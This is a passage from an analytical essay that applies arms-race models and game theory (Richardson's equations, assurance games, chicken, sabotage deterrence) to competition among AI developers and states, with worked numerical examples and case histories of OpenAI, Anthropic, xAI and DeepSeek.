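Secrecy protects a developer from theft, but it also prevents rivals from seeing what the developer is building. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, and he expects that even security of that standard would leave rival AI teams close behind. In another, Zaidi and Dafoe warn that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's own deliberations and make others trust it less. If both are right, a secretive developer does itself serious harm for a short lead. It could reduce that harm by guarding its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained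 model, while publishing what the model can do. This would resemble strengthening a missile silo, which Jervis classed as purely defensive because it does not make a first strike easier.

**Cyber models** that find flaws in software are harder to classify as defensive or offensive. A company can use one to repair its own programs before release, and a single repair can protect millions of users. But an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, and many organisations install updates late. Defenders therefore benefit if developers give the models to software makers first and the repairs spread quickly. Even then, a rival government can't tell whether a laboratory is reporting every flaw it finds or keeping some for its own government's spies. As with submarines, giving up the research is unattractive because a country that can't search for flaws doesn't know how exposed it is.

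Safety research can also make models more useful. Researchers developed the method of training models on human ratings of the models' answers partly to make AI follow human wishes, and it later helped turn text predictors into popular chatbots. When a company hires more safety researchers, its competitors may therefore suspect that it is also about to release a stronger product. The company can lessen this suspicion by publishing its safety methods, but doing so also helps them compete.

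Vaynman and Volpe propose moving some of these steps into the bottom row by having leading states and companies make military AI recognisable, for example with verifiable watermarks or separate hardware. This might calm fears about ordinary commercial models, but a country could still convert a civilian model for military use, and a rival would have to trust its own ability to detect this.

### Richardson's arms race

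Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit in World War I. His model of an arms race, as explained by Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, follows the level of arms x of one country and y of another:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is the speed at which a country's arms grow or shrink. Three things determine it:

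- Reaction (k and l) is how strongly a country responds to the other's arms.
- Fatigue (a and b) is how strongly the burden of its own arms holds it back.
- Grievance (g and h) is a constant push to arm, whatever the other side has.

Suppose both sides have a fatigue of 1, a grievance of 1 and the same reaction k. They stop arming when kx − x + 1 = 0, which gives:

resting level = 1/(1 − k)

With a reaction of 0.5, both sides settle at 2. With a reaction of 0.9, they settle at 10, so a reaction 1.8 times as strong produces five times the arms. The gap to the final level halves every 1.4 units of time at 0.5, but only every 6.9 units at 0.9. At a reaction of exactly 1, fatigue only cancels out the reaction, so grievance keeps raising both sides' arms at a steady rate. Above 1, both sides arm faster and faster.

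A race can settle even when one side reacts strongly, if the other reacts weakly enough. It settles if the product of the two sides' fatigues is greater than the product of their reactions (ab > kl). For example, if one side's reaction is 2 and the other's is 0.4, the product is 0.8 and the race still settles, at 15 for the first side and 7 for the second.

Two sides can race even when both have goodwill. With a grievance of −1, each would disarm if left alone. But if both have a reaction of 1.5, a level of 2 becomes a tipping point. They disarm completely if both start below it and race without limit if both start above it.

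Slow reactions can destabilize a race that would otherwise settle. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) model an arms race in which both sides respond late to their own arms as well as to their rival's. With fatigue set at 1 per year, the modelled race settles if the delay is below about 12.6 months when the reaction is 0.5, or about 10 months when it is 0.9. With longer delays, the two sides overshoot in turn, by more each time. Faria and Martynyuk also found that an earlier calculation had put the limit three times too high. Data centres can take more than a year to plan and build, so delays of this length are plausible in AI. However, the result depends on both sides being slow to feel the cost of their own arms. If only the response to the rival is late, the symmetric race settles however long the delay,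 as long as reaction is weaker than fatigue.

In Richardson's equations, x and y could represent two AI developers' spending on computing power. The equations leave out budget limits, differences in quality and decisions to fight or negotiate. Richardson said they describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Adding a third competitor can make a race unstable even if any two of the competitors would reach a stable level of spending on their own.

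Richardson's assumption of fatigue, that the cost of existing arms slows further buildup, is especially doubtful for AI companies. Warships cost money to keep, but a data centre can earn money that pays for the next one. Smith cites a related argument by Brito and Intriligator that military technologies with increasing returns (where each addition brings more than the last) do not fit Richardson's framework.

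Evidence for the model is weak even for ordinary arms. Richardson took the exponential growth in European military spending from 1908 to 1914 as support. Smith points out that pressure from a country's own armed forces and arms makers could produce the same growth, as could two countries responding separately to a third. Some of the better evidence for a stable pattern of action and reaction comes from India and Pakistan between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Rising AI budgets could likewise come from rivalry, or from several companies seeing the same growing market.

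### When restraint invites exploitation

If the security dilemma explains a conflict, threats make it worse and reassurance helps. Political scientists call this the spiral model. A country punishes its rival in the hope of better behaviour, but the frightened rival becomes more hostile, and the country concludes that its first punishment was too mild. In the deterrence model, concessions make the conflict worse because they convince an aggressor that threats work. The aggressor then demands more and may ignore a final warning that is serious. Jervis gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, where awareness of the security dilemma misled leaders into treating Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and their policy helped to destroy Europe.

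The MIT OpenCourseWare handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* gives conditions for choosing between firmness and conciliation. Firmness is safer if the other side is an aggressor and knows it, if its claims are illegitimate, if it is strong enough to think it forced a concession, or if a concession would give it resources for further demands. Conciliation is safer if the other side sincerely believes it is defending itself, even if outsiders disagree.

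These conditions support arguments both for and against American limits on selling AI chips to China. Chips can strengthen the buyer in the next dispute, and China is already a strong state. Both points favour keeping the limits. But the Chinese government may sincerely see the limits as an attempt to hold back its economy, in which case it has another reason to build its own chips. Sharing safety test results is an easier choice because it reassures a rival without giving it much new power, as long as the results do not reveal how to build dangerous capabilities.

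### Why rival laboratories began

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer acts from fear. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, notes that fear of loss and hope of gain can lead to the same hostile act, so historians need private documents to tell the two apart. If fear is the cause, those documents should show that their writers worried about the other side, saw their own conduct as protective, and welcomed steps that made both sides safer.

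OpenAI's dispute with Elon Musk, one of its founders, made many of its early emails public. Google had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that people could almost certainly not be stopped from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a project that would belong to the world through a nonprofit but pay its staff like a start-up, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Emails published by OpenAI show that in November 2015 he planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he feared that its head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

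Musk's ambition became more visible after OpenAI was founded. In 2017 he wanted to be its chief executive. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes an email in which his co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk also tried to bring OpenAI into Tesla. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that he gave even Tesla only a small chance of becoming a "counterweight to Google".

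Fear best explains why the founders started OpenAI and chose Google as the rival to beat. Ambition explains more of the later struggle over who would run it. Profit explains the least in 2015, since the founders chose nonprofit ownership, although Musk had suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it. The emails are not neutral evidence, because Altman was trying to recruit Musk, who was rich and already feared AI, and both sides of the lawsuit had reasons to publicise the messages that helped them.

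Fear and ambition are also hard to separate, because Musk could have wanted control to keep it from Google. Jervis found the same difficulty in the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba partly to put pressure on the West in Berlin, which looks offensive, but much of his aim there was to protect East Germany and keep nuclear weapons from West Germany.

OpenAI's founding fits the security dilemma only in part. The founders saw their project as protection against Google, but it gave Google a new competitor and eventually led Google to release its own chatbot faster. The founders objected to Google being first, so this was more than a misunderstanding that Google could have resolved by promising to behave well. Jervis calls a conflict a "deep" security dilemma when both sides would settle for safety but no arrangement can make both feel safe. AI developers are in this position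 if each believes that the world is safe only under its own lead.

Anthropic began in 2021, when Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI. What is known about their motives comes mostly from their own public explanations. They argued that powerful AI was likely to arrive anyway, and that careful developers should be among the leaders so that they could study the strongest models and influence the rest of the industry. This resembles Altman's argument about Google in 2015. Anthropic's early conduct gives some support to the view that fear motivated the founders more than profit. By its own account, the company had a version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after ChatGPT had changed the market. But fear of careless AI was not enough reason to found a company that builds frontier models. The founders also had to believe that they would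 do it better than others, which is a form of ambition even if their concern was sincere. Profit became more important as the company grew, because it had to sell its models to pay for the next ones.

xAI is the clearest case of ambition. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later criticised the company for being closed and too close to Microsoft. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months. He set up xAI the same month. He might have done both out of fear if he expected the pause to fail, but his earlier attempt to run OpenAI suggests that he also wanted a leading role. Whatever he intended, if rivals read the letter as an attempt to gain time, they had a reason to distrust the next proposal for restraint.

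### American reactions to DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. The model reasoned about as well as OpenAI's best public model at the time, and anyone could download it. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring forward some releases. Dario Amodei argued that the United States should enforce its limits on chip exports more strictly.

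The profit motive explains OpenAI's haste at least as well as fear does, because a free model directly threatened its sales. Amodei defended export limits on security grounds, but Anthropic also had a commercial interest in them because they hold back its competitors. Fear seems to have played a larger part in the US government's decision in April 2025 to require a licence for Nvidia's sales of H20 chips to China. But the administration agreed in July to allow the sales again, and in August it arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue. Officials would probably not have accepted a share of the revenue if they had seen the chips mainly as a danger to the country.

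DeepSeek's R1 also cannot explain all of the steep rise in American spending after January 2025, even though the rise would look like a reaction to China on a chart. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to 500 billion dollars on American data centres, on January 21, one day after R1 appeared, so they must have planned it earlier.

China's response is some evidence of a spiral. In 2025, its regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips and urged them to use Chinese ones. American export limits strengthened the case for this, but they were not the only cause, because Beijing had wanted an independent chip industry for at least a decade.

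### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states could deter each other from racing for dominance in AI. The proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Hatz summarises its logic as mutual vulnerability, meaning that no state tries to dominate because its rivals could attack the infrastructure it needs.

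If one country approaches AI that could give it lasting power over others, or that it might lose control of, a rival has a strong reason to disrupt the project rather than wait to see how it ends. The rival could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on the model's training, then attack the power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. If the first country expects this, it gains little by rushing. "Superintelligence Strategy" combines this deterrence with keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and making the United States more competitive.

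A threat to sabotage AI development works only if the rival making it can detect the work it wants to stop. Satellites can spot large data centres but not a better training method, and a country might divide its work among many sites. Supporters of this kind of deterrence can answer that thousands of people work on frontier models, which gives spies many ways in, and that the most powerful models still need enormous amounts of computing power.

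It is also unclear when a state should act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and a rival that strikes too early would be attacking an ordinary commercial project. Governments could agree on a warning line, such as AI that does AI research with almost no human help. They might disagree about whether a project had crossed it, but Cold War threats also worked without perfectly clear lines. Hatz reports a more basic worry from Boudreaux and colleagues, who studied the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They think the treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, and they see no comparable shared understanding about AI yet.

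Sabotage may also achieve too little. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which destroys a country, a cyberattack may delay a project by only weeks, and copies of the model can survive elsewhere. Repeated delays could still make a secret race unattractive and leave time for negotiation. Stronger attacks would cause more delay but could start a war between nuclear powers. James Fearon argues that AI cannot neutralise a nuclear deterrent. If so, such an attack seems unnecessary, because a state that keeps its deterrent can survive a rival's lead. But its leaders might not believe that in a crisis, and Karl Mueller warns in the same volume that fear of a coming breakthrough alone could lead them to strike.

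Mueller also considers how a country could avert attacks on its AI projects. It could protect them so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals, for example by being more open or sharing technology. It is hard to make a convincing threat of retaliation when the attacker may stay hidden, as with many cyberattacks and acts of sabotage. A country might even blame a rival for an ordinary accident.

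Deterrence by sabotage requires AI projects to stay vulnerable, so protecting them creates a new security dilemma. Jervis described the same problem in nuclear strategy, where defending cities against missiles could be threatening because a state whose people were safe from retaliation would be freer to attack. This was one reason for the agreements that limited missile defences. An American company that improves its security against thieves may also make its data centres harder to sabotage. The Chinese government could see this as preparation for an unstoppable bid for dominance. But if the company left its data centres exposed, criminals could use the same weaknesses to steal its models. Baum and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, suggest that states should threaten to retaliate against attacks on essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers can coexist. That would protect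 the projects that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep at risk, so a government could not fully follow both proposals.

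## When a developer would hold back if its rivals did

A developer that races only because it fears its rivals might stop if it trusted them to stop too, while one that sees more to gain than to lose from racing would continue regardless. Game theorists distinguish these cases by how each side ranks four outcomes: both hold back, both race, it races alone, or it holds back alone. The rankings work the same way for companies and states.

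### Three games and the beliefs behind them

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side most wants to race while the other holds back. Its second choice is for both to hold back, its third is for both to race, and its last is to hold back while the other races. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would be better off if both held back.

In an assurance game, also called the stag hunt, each side likes joint restraint best and racing alone second. A side that expects its rival to hold back has no reason to race, but neither side wants to be the only one holding back. Joint restraint and joint racing are therefore both stable.

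The game of Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other to see who swerves first. Each side would most like to race alone, and its second choice is for both to hold back. The worst outcome for each is that both race, so a side that is sure its rival will race prefers to hold back.

A developer's beliefs about AI determine which game it is in. Suppose it values winning safely at 1, a rival's safe win at −1 and everyone holding back at 0. If the winner loses control of its AI, the result is a disaster worth −9 to both sides. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

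| Chance that the winner loses control | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Assurance game |
| 5% if one side races, 30% if both do | 0.5 | 0 | −2.7 | −1.4 | Chicken |

In the first row, racing alone is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, which is better than the 0 from joint restraint. At a 20 percent risk it is worth −1, so a developer with a restrained rival would rather hold back as well. The game changes at the point where racing alone is worth exactly as much as joint restraint:

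critical risk = value of winning / (value of winning + harm of disaster)

With these numbers it is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. It would be 50 percent for a developer that thought disaster was only as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent for one that thought disaster was 99 times as bad.

This formula doesn't include the harm of a rival's win, because a rival that holds back doesn't win. So the common argument that it would be terrible for China, or a less careful company, to win the race does not show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. That harm does affect how much a developer must trust its rivals before it holds back.

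The formula uses the decision-maker's own values, which may differ from what is good for humanity. A chief executive who hopes that superintelligent AI will cure ageing could value winning almost as much as they fear disaster. Another may think the danger is negligible. Two rivals can therefore expect different payoffs from the same choices, and the more cautious one may not know it.

A developer that expects AI to be both safe and profitable might even prefer joint racing to joint restraint. Game theorists call this situation deadlock. Trust doesn't help, because neither side wants joint restraint. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that each round of their experiment, taken alone, was a deadlock, and that only the risk of a setback at the end counted against joint racing.

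The race is a game of Chicken if two racers are much more dangerous than one and losing to a rival is bearable by comparison. Two racers might be more dangerous because both cut corners or because their rivalry leads to war. Trust is of limited use here too, because each side would race if it expected its rival to hold back. Each side gains by convincing its rival that it cannot stop, for instance by signing data centre contracts that it can't cancel.

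### How much trust is enough

Trust matters most in the assurance game. Suppose each side gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races against a restrained rival, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back against a racer. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, then:

value of holding back = 4q

value of racing = 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

Holding back makes sense only if 4q is at least 2 + q, so q, the chance that the rival holds back, must be at least two thirds. A developer that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to hold back will race, even though it would most prefer that both hold back.

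In general, the trust needed depends on two differences. One is what a developer loses by holding back against a racer instead of racing too, here 2 − 0 = 2. The other is what it gains by holding back with a restrained rival instead of racing alone, here 4 − 3 = 1. The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the two, 2/(2 + 1). Small changes in the payoffs can move it a long way:

| Change to the payoffs | Trust needed |
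|---|---|
| No change | 67% |
| Racing against a restrained rival pays 3.5 instead of 3 | 80% |
| Racing against a restrained rival pays 3.9 instead of 3 | 95% |
| Joint racing pays 1 instead of 2 | 50% |
| Holding back against a racer pays 1 instead of 0 | 50% |

A technical advance that makes it more valuable to race ahead alone could end a period of restraint even if no developer becomes more hostile. Google needs less trust in its rivals than a start-up does, because it loses less if it holds back alone. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, includes a stag hunt with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. With those payoffs, a developer does better by holding back only if its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

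A developer needs more confidence that its rival will hold back if it considers the rival's win more harmful. In the earlier example with a 20 percent risk, it needs to be 44 percent sure that the rival will hold back if it values the rival's safe win at −1, and 62 percent sure if it values that win at −3. Hostility therefore makes restraint harder without turning the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

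Having more rivals also makes it harder for a developer to hold back. If a single racer is enough to remove the benefit of everyone else's restraint, a developer has to trust all its rivals at once. Each of the five main American developers has four American rivals. Suppose a developer thinks each rival is 90 percent likely to hold back and that they decide independently. The chance that all four hold back is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. This is just below two thirds, so the developer races. If all five reason this way, all five race, even though each thought each of the others was very likely to hold back.

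The developer would have held back if it had been slightly more confident, 90.4 percent, that each rival would too. If DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI also count as rivals, the chance that all seven hold back falls to 48 percent, and the developer would need to be 94.4 percent sure that each one will.

The assumption of independence probably makes the problem look worse than it is. A serious accident or a new law would affect several companies in the same way, and if they all made the same choice, the chance that all held back could be close to 90 percent. A single company that keeps racing may also do little harm if it is far behind, so the risk depends on how many rivals are close enough to take the lead.

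### How a little doubt can undo restraint

So far the developer's confidence in its rivals has been a fixed number, but in practice it has to guess what they will do while they guess what it will do. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that this mutual guessing can destroy restraint even when almost everyone wants it. In the paper's model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Nearly all governments would prefer that neither build, but a few would build no matter what the other did, and no government knows which kind it is facing.

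Suppose a government loses 10 if only its rival has the new weapons and gains 0.4 if only it has them. The cost of building them is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 8, and each government knows only its own cost. This cost can be political or moral as well as financial. The 5 percent of governments with a cost below 0.4 build whatever their rival does.

Every government therefore faces at least a 5 percent chance of an armed rival. This makes arming worthwhile for any government whose cost of doing so is below 0.88 (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.4), which is 11 percent of them. But if 11 percent arm, the danger is greater, and arming becomes worthwhile for 18 percent. Repeating this step raises the share to 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82 percent, and then to everyone. All governments arm, although all of them would have been better off if nobody had, and 95 percent would have preferred that to any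 other outcome.

The governments in this model end up in an arms race even though they understand the situation perfectly, whereas Jervis thought such spirals happen partly because leaders fail to understand them.

The chain of reasoning continues only if there are always governments slightly more reluctant than the last. If 5 percent always built and everyone else had a cost between 4 and 8, it would stop immediately, because a 5 percent danger is enough to make only governments with a cost below 0.88 build. Baliga and Sjöström also found that the chain cannot take hold if everyone knows one side's preferences. For AI developers, this suggests that a few reckless competitors threaten restraint less when all the others are clearly cautious. The threat is greatest when developers' attitudes range from reckless to careful with no gap between them.

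Talking might also help, although every government would like its rival to disarm and so has a reason to claim peaceful intentions. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each government says either "Dove" or "Hawk" before deciding whether to arm. The peaceful majority truthfully say "Dove", and the most aggressive governments lie and say it too. A group in between, which cares most about matching its rival's choice, says "Hawk".

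If both governments say "Hawk", each learns that the other is not among the most aggressive, and neither builds. If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both build. If both say "Dove", the peaceful ones hold back and the aggressive ones build. Talking helps because the in-between governments identify themselves by saying "Hawk", which breaks the chain of reasoning that otherwise leads every government to build. If the most aggressive governments are rare enough, talking reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

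Such talk carries information only if some speakers want to match their rival more than they want to reassure it. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models a case in which every kind of speaker wants the listener to be as cooperative as possible. They all say whatever achieves this, so the listener learns nothing, however many rounds of talk there are. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed the test ban treaty of 1963. But when Hitler agreed in 1935 to limit his fleet to 35 percent of Britain's, he had no intention of keeping his word.

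In a prisoner's dilemma, talk of this kind achieves nothing, because each side would race even if it believed the other's promise. Whether it can help AI developers therefore depends on which game they are playing, and researchers who have modelled the race disagree about that.

### Whether the danger outweighs the prize

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, model two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. The country that develops artificial general intelligence first gets A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B. If one accelerates and the other doesn't, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if:

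(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating against a rival that doesn't. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, acceleration raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent, which is worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If the loss from the danger is less than 1.6, both countries accelerate. If it is greater, they are in an assurance game. The report's title describes only one of these two cases. With a loss of 2, for instance, each country would hold back if it were at least 80 percent sure that the other would too.

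In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country with an accelerating rival always accelerates too, because the model assumes that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so holding back cannot make the world any safer. But two rushed projects are probably more dangerous than one. If the cost is 1 when one country accelerates and 3 when both do, joint acceleration is worth 3 to each, while a country that holds back alone gets 3.4, so the game becomes chicken. Abraham and colleagues dismiss chicken as unrealistic, but their model fixes the cost, and they list a cost that rises when both accelerate as a possible extension.

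In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), holding back does make the world safer. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a state that pauses and wins has none. The main variable is how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of a safe win. For two equally capable states, with a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give three ranges:

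- If the catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game.
- Above 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does.

If the technology is twice as uncertain, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed is less likely to win the race. If one state is so far ahead that it has a 95 percent chance of winning when both behave alike, it has little to lose by pausing, but the state behind still races unless the catastrophe is at least 3.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion.

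These results depend on the assumption that one state still develops superintelligence after a joint pause, with each state's odds of winning the same as in a race but with no danger. Such a pause is closer to a careful race than to a moratorium, and the model assumes that it is enough to solve the safety problem. A pause that left the problem unsolved would be worth much less to both sides.

The model also allows only two choices, while real developers can cheat a little, so restraint that looks stable as an all-or-nothing choice may not survive small breaches. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, in the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player who chose Unsafe in every round against an opponent who always chose Safe could expect about 49 points, fewer than the 59 from joint safety. But a player who chose Unsafe in only one round out of nine would have won the whole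 prize with a 7 percent risk of losing it, and could expect about 103 points.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, which would move the race towards the assurance game. Most of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. It includes an open letter calling for a pause, opinion polls, the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety and President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, presents the same argument for a wider audience and concedes that investment and official rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks.

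One reader of that essay objected that China is not racing to superintelligence, and that its policy documents favour spreading cheap models and using AI in industry. If this is right, the United States already has a restrained rival, and in an assurance game it could safely hold back too. If it still chose to race, either its government would prefer racing alone to joint restraint, which rules out an assurance game, or it would not believe the evidence.

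### What a victory would be worth

Many American arguments for racing start from the belief that superintelligence would give its owner complete military dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made such an argument in 2024. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the belief for the sake of argument but conclude that it is a reason not to race.

If AI could overwhelm a nuclear power, that power would have good reason to attack the project before it was complete. Such an AI would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own government. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States. On this view, winning is worth much less than Aschenbrenner supposed, and states are in what Katzke and Futerman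 call a trust dilemma, their name for the assurance game.

They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 if both states hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which doesn't fit the game they describe.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back even if it is only 11 percent sure that its rival will, so they think an agreement could work with checks that are far from perfect.

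Another of their examples requires much more trust. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will develop superintelligence instead, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control. It therefore goes ahead, and would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent sure that China would not build superintelligence. A little trust is therefore enough only if governments fear a race much more than they fear defeat, and a hawkish government may not.

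The whole argument also applies only to people who expect complete dominance. A government might want better AI for economic growth, spying or a modest military advantage, and see little risk of war or disaster in pursuing it. Katzke and Futerman reply that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. This is true in principle, but developers improve their models in small steps, so a rival may find it hard to tell when a country has moved from seeking a general lead to racing to superintelligence.

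### When rivals can sabotage each other

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, includes the possibility of harming a rival's project. In its first game, the American and Chinese economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other whatever its rival does, so both choose sabotage. This is a prisoner's dilemma with sabotage in place of racing. The prospect of powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of striking first all make the conflict worse. Cooperation may become possible if the model includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or a loss of control.

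Sabotage is a country's best choice in every case only if the country gains more from it than it loses to retaliation. That is doubtful if the victim can identify the attacker and hit back hard. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, proposes that the two countries rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

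Root's first game also counts against the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) that states deter bids for dominance by threatening sabotage. The threat deters a state only if it can expect its rivals to leave it alone when it holds back. If states benefit from sabotaging a rival whatever the rival does, holding back doesn't protect a state, and the threat gives it no reason to slow down.

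### Companies that care only about profit

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found that two firms can hold back even if they care only about profit. In their model, the firms can change speed at any time, and safety research advances at a steady pace that is slower than a firm's top speed. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Firms hold back by pacing, which means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

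Suppose that a year of racing would raise a firm's own profits by 30 percent and lower its rival's by 25 percent, and that a firm that paces itself for safety advances half as fast. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by 30 minus 25, or 5 percent a year. If both pace themselves, profits grow by 2.5 percent, so joint racing adds only 2.5 percentage points a year. But a firm that paces itself while its rival races gives up half of its own 30 percent gain and still loses the full 25 percent to its rival's progress, which leaves it 15 percentage points a year worse off than if it had raced.

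If the yearly risk of disaster is constant, the game changes at 2.5 percent and again at 15 percent. Below 2.5 percent, the extra growth is worth the risk and the firms race. Above 15 percent, a firm would slow down at least briefly even if its rival kept racing, so permanent racing is no longer stable. In between, each firm paces if it expects the other to pace and races if it expects the other to race. Fierce competition for customers widens this middle range. If a firm's progress lowered its rival's profits by only 5 percent, the range would run from 12.5 to 15 percent.

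Faster safety research favours pacing in this model, because firms can then grow faster without taking risks. Making it less risky to get ahead of safety research favours racing, much as Stafford and colleagues found for states. A company that wants its rivals to slow down may therefore do more good by speeding up safety research than by making reckless development slightly less dangerous.

The firms in the model ignore harm to the public, and pacing would be easier if they took it into account. But the basic model also assumes that each firm can see the other's progress and respond at once. Real developers use new models internally before releasing them, so rivals see their progress late. When Fudenberg and Koh add this delay, a firm can build a lead before its rival notices, which makes breaking away more tempting. When the risk always stays in the middle range, the firms can keep pacing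 only if the delay is short enough.

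## Why and how AI developers form alliances

A developer that cannot count on its rivals to hold back can look for partners. States usually form alliances by treaty and promise to defend each other in war, but AI developers promise each other much less. They buy from one another, exchange warnings about attacks, write common standards and make deals with governments. Scholars of international relations disagree about why states form alliances, and their explanations predict different partners for an AI company.

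### Balancing, bandwagoning and buck-passing

A state can respond to a strong or threatening rival by balancing, which means offsetting the rival's strength. Waltz distinguished internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own strength, from external balancing, in which it joins with others. Britain did both before World War I, building more battleships than Germany and settling its colonial disputes with France and Russia. An AI developer balances internally when it buys more chips, and externally when it pools resources with other developers. Waltz thought internal balancing more reliable, because an ally may desert its partner or drag it into a quarrel.

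Bandwagoning means joining a strong or threatening actor instead of opposing it. For example, Finland fought the Soviet Union in World War II, lost, and signed a defence treaty with it in 1948. A small AI company bandwagons if it stops training its own frontier models and builds its products on the leader's models.

A state can also pass the buck by leaving others to oppose a threat. In the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped someone else would do most of the work of stopping Germany. Passing the buck is tempting because protection from a common threat also benefits those who didn't help provide it. Suppose that stopping a threat costs $10 million and is worth $6 million to each of three companies. No company would pay for it alone. If they split the cost equally, each pays about $3.3 million and gains about $2.7 million overall. But if one company leaves the other two to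 pay $5 million each, it keeps the full $6 million benefit, and the others may carry on because they still gain $1 million each.

### Walt on threat and Schweller on profit

Waltz expected states to balance against power. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt argued that they balance against threats, which depend on more than power. The United States and its allies were richer than the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War, so if states joined the weaker side, more of them should have joined the Soviet Union. Western European governments allied with the United States because the Soviet army was close, was equipped to invade them and served a government they considered aggressive.

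In Walt's theory, the level of threat depends on a rival's total power, its proximity, its offensive ability and its perceived intent. He studied several dozen alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found balancing much more common than bandwagoning. Two AI companies are close if they sell similar models to the same customers, and geography matters little. Perceived intent is the theory's weak point, because a scholar who already knows whom a state opposed can usually find evidence that the state considered that rival hostile.

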